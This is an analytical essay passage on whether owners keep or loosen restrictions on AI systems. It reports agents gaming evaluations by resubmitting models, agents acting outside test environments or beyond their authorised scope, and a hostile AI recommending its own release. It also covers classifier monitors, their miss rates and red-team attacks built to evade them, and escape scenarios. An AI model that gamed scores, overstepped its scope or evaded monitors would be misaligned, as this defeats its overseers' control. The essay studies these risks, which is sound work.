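Bob wanted an oracle that would help with AI safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested something close to this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), as part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules.

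Five agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up, and a separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour on a single graphics chip. An evaluator scored the result on three to five public tests without showing the agent any test questions, and the agent tried again.

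According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, they also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents did not know about. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. This comparison exaggerates the agents' lead because it sets their best method against the average human proposal. Anthropic puts the lead over the best human proposal at 20%.

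Anthropic does not treat the agents' and human researchers' results as directly comparable. The 28 humans had up to eight hours to develop a method and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' best result came from about 150 attempts, so luck raised it. The tests also only approximate how a model behaves once people are using it.

These agents were not boxed. They searched the web, wrote and ran code, and read one another's results on a shared forum. In the experiment on flattery, Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they cut off the internet, but removing the initial literature review reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so these results are suggestive at most. They are still encouraging for anyone who wants narrower channels, because a folder of papers is much easier to control than a live internet connection.

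The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope that random noise would raise its score, which was the only trick that ever got a method near the top of the rankings. The check meant to reject any fix that damaged a model's general abilities was too coarse, and could miss drops of about 11 points. All ten winning methods passed it, even though they all made their models somewhat worse at following precise instructions.

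In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its data had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The best dataset had about 2,400 examples, few enough for a person to read in full. This is a fairly narrow channel for such a valuable result, although someone reading the examples might not foresee how they would change the model.

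Bob would probably object that an AI is now shaping another AI, which is what frightened him when Alice let hers suggest theorems. He would have a point about hostile systems, because a fix could pass every test and still leave a fault that no test covers. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures are too new or too rare to have a test, so the agents have no test result to improve. As in mathematics, AI can already do a lot of safety research where people have a good way to check the work, but they lack such checks for the problems that worry Bob most.

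### Scientist AI

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors make the most ambitious current claim that an AI which only answers questions could be valuable enough. They propose a system called Scientist AI. One part would come up with theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Neither part would have goals of its own.

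In an old reply to oracle proposals, quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI needs goals to decide which facts to gather and which lines of thought to follow. Bengio's side hopes that training can settle those choices in advance, leaving a predictor that has no goals. The 2026 theorem on honest predictors supports that hope under certain conditions, but a perfectly safe predictor can still be of little use.

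The 2025 paper proposes that Scientist AI could speed up research, including research on AI safety, and act as a guardrail for AIs that do have goals. Before such an AI acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

The guardrail is a clever answer to Bob because its output is as narrow as Alice's, just one number per action, yet it could make a much more powerful system safer to use. However, it has to be right about actions that no human can judge, which is far harder than checking a proof. It would also protect people only from AIs whose owners had chosen to install it.

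## Why owners loosen the box, and when they tighten it

According to Premise 5, owners or their rivals will widen a narrow box. Nobody owns a superintelligence yet, so the best available evidence is how companies and users treat the AI systems they already have. Many of those systems have restrictions, and their owners often have to decide whether to relax them.

### Lost value, rivalry and the wish to delegate

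The owner of an AI is rarely one person. Danaher's summary for the IEET describes Bostrom's picture of the first superintelligence project, in which wealthy backers, perhaps governments, hire engineers to build the machine. Either group might turn against a box, the backers because the AI may do less than they paid for, and the engineers because they have to work with the box's alarms. A tripwire might shut the project down when it detects a radio signal, signs that the AI's goals are changing, or unusually fast improvement. Bostrom thought developers could grow impatient with repeated interruptions and undermine the system. That seems likely when fast improvement sets off the alarm, because improving the AI is the engineers' job.

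Rivalry can push owners to loosen a box even if they would prefer to keep it. *Thinking inside the box* warned in 2012 that a race between projects favours those who cut corners on safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is good evidence that rivalry affects what a company will promise, though Anthropic still paused some of its work later that year.

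Even an owner with no rivals might want to delegate. In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it but does not drive the car. He called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which works out the best action and then carries it out. Gwern replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people really want to be at their destination without having to drive, rather than to get good directions.

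Gwern adds that the person who approves each action becomes the slowest part of the process. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. The overseer's share of the delay grows as AI gets faster. Suppose an AI works for nine hours and a person then spends an hour reviewing the result. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, its work takes about five minutes, and the review takes up more than 90% of the total time.

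Human reviewers may also stop adding much to an AI's work. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Removing the person would then improve the play as well as speed it up. But chess players can see who won, and their programs are not trying to deceive them. The owners of a superintelligence might remove a human reviewer who seemed to contribute nothing, and only later find out what harm the reviewer had been preventing.

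Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. Premise 5 is a stronger claim because it requires that this pressure overcome those obstacles.

### Whether acting makes an AI more capable

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. Some data teaches an AI much more than other data, so an AI that can choose what to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next should learn more from the same effort. Medical trials show the same advantage, since researchers who analyse results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. An agent can also behave like a tool by choosing not to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as the tool.

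Gwern's argument gives owners a reason to build an AI that makes choices, but only some of those choices require loosening the box. An AI needs a new output channel to order a laboratory experiment or search the internet, but not to decide which part of a document to read closely or how long to work on a problem. Large language models also acquire much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the outside world.

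*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, gives another reason why a tool might not remain one. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, using whatever resources its owner has. One of those resources is the AI, which may be far better at the job than the others, so the best plan may be to let the AI pursue the goal itself. This is close to Vinge's prisoner, whose helpful advice sets him free, except that here the advice can be honest. A hostile AI could recommend the same plan, so the owner can't tell from the recommendation alone whether the AI is hostile. The owner could ask for plans that leave the AI out, but would then know that a more effective plan was probably available.

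### What restrictions cost today

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much usefulness current agents lose under restrictions. It tested 12 coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) on the same 89 tasks under three sets of rules. The first gave the agent full control of its computer and unrestricted internet access. The second only took away its administrator rights. The third restricted its privileges further, let it reach only approved internet addresses, and made most of the file system read-only.

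All 12 agents did worse under the strictest rules. They completed between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points fewer tasks, and their costs rose by between 16% and 167%. Two of them show how differently agents can respond:

| Rules | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Luna: cost of 89 tasks | Grok 4.5: tasks completed | Grok 4.5: cost of 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 71.9% | $13.28 | 82.0% | $46.20 |
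| No administrator rights | 56.6% | $14.25 | 73.0% | $81.59 |
| Strictest rules | 53.9% | $15.41 | 74.9% | $123.49 |

Removing administrator rights accounted for 15.3 of the 18 points that OpenAI's Luna lost. xAI's Grok did slightly better under the strictest rules than under the milder ones, although with three attempts per task this may be chance. For both agents, most or all of the lost success came from a rule that left the internet completely open. Blocking most of the internet and protecting the files reduced their success little further, though the cost of running Grok kept rising. This shows that benefit and danger don't always fall together, because internet access is one of the first things a box is supposed to remove.

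The rules made only seven of the 89 tasks impossible. Davidovich and colleagues found solutions to the other 82 that complied with the strictest rules, so much of the loss came from agents failing to find a permitted solution. The agents also discovered the rules only when a command failed, and many then ran out of time or handed in wrong answers. The measured losses are slightly too high because the tests for two tasks rejected some valid solutions. Better agents that knew the rules in advance might lose less.

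The level of detail in the rules also affects how much an agent can get done. *Sapien* (2026) describes software that generates a policy for each task before an agent starts work. The policies often stopped agents from finishing, because the generator had no access to the agent's working environment and made wrong assumptions about the data or the steps involved. Even so, agents completed more tasks under these policies than under a cruder system, a list of permitted tools, on one benchmark and in two of four runs on another. A list that permits email allows any message to anyone, so the generator tended to leave email off.

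Two other designs protect agents from outsiders who hide malicious instructions in web pages or emails. Debenedetti and colleagues' *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced CaMeL, which enforces a fixed security policy. According to Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL lowers task success by several points and uses 2.8 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *ClawGuard* (2026) tested a guard that either rejected every action needing approval or let users approve up to three per task, and described the loss of usefulness as limited. In both cases, the agent itself is trying to help. A box for a hostile AI would have to restrict much more, so it would probably reduce usefulness more than these results suggest.

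Many organisations nevertheless limit network access and administrator rights for staff and ordinary software, and coding agents increasingly work under the same controls. This counts against the strongest version of premise 5, since a firm that wanted only to complete as many tasks per dollar as possible would remove the controls.

### How people use the freedom to approve less

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. They could instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. Their other option was to turn off every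 prompt with the "dangerously-skip-permissions" setting.

Experienced users loosen the controls more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Some of this difference may be selection, since people who dislike handing over control may never reach 750 sessions. The longest uninterrupted runs also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust or more ambitious projects contributed alongside better AI.

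Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this reading. Across about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice.

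People supervise agents less on difficult tasks. On tasks such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security holes, people had some involvement in 67% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks. Complex tasks have many more steps, so approving every step takes longer, and mistakes may also be harder to spot.

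Requiring human approval often provides very little protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. Most of the approved commands were probably safe, so to test whether people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

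Auto mode replaces the human approval with a classifier, an AI that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring human approval as well would have added almost no protection in this study. But the testers were working on projects that weren't their own, and people may be more careful when their own work is at risk.

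Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users on 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would get the same default the following week. It says business customers using auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, and its *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions. Both figures come from the company selling the product, but they show what it gains commercially from fewer prompts.

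Loosening the box in this way may have made it safer. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users could explain part of the gap. Even so, premise 5 is worrying only if a looser box is more dangerous, and an owner who replaces a weak check with a better one can give the AI more freedom without adding danger.

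This works less well against a hostile AI, which could look for the 11% of dangerous commands that the classifier misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks built to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Strict controls can also lead people to bypass them. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely. An owner may therefore get more safety from a moderate restriction that people follow than from a strict one they switch off.

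### When companies tightened the box

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their test environments, and both companies responded by restricting systems they had strong commercial reasons to keep running. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later resumed most of this work.

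In September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that an incident on 20 September had prompted the decision, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

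These decisions are the best evidence against treating premise 5 as inevitable. Both companies had paying customers, strong rivals and agents that were more useful with fewer restrictions, and they still gave up some of that value for a time. Anthropic did so about six months after it dropped its pledge to pause, so a company can still stop when it sees a reason, even if it no longer promises to.

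A company can loosen some restrictions while tightening others. Anthropic gave Claude Code more freedom in the same month that it disclosed its halt to cyber evaluations. The circumstances differed, because Claude Code's users had a new automatic check, while the halted work carried risks of its own. Neither decision therefore shows whether owners in general prefer tight boxes or loose ones.

How owners treat today's systems is only indirect evidence of how they would treat a superintelligence. Coders may skip approvals partly because most mistakes do little lasting harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. People who believed that one wrong approval could end in disaster might be much stricter, but they would also have far more to gain from loosening a superintelligence's box.

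The pauses also depended on incidents that people noticed and survived. The first escape of a superintelligence might not give its owners that chance.
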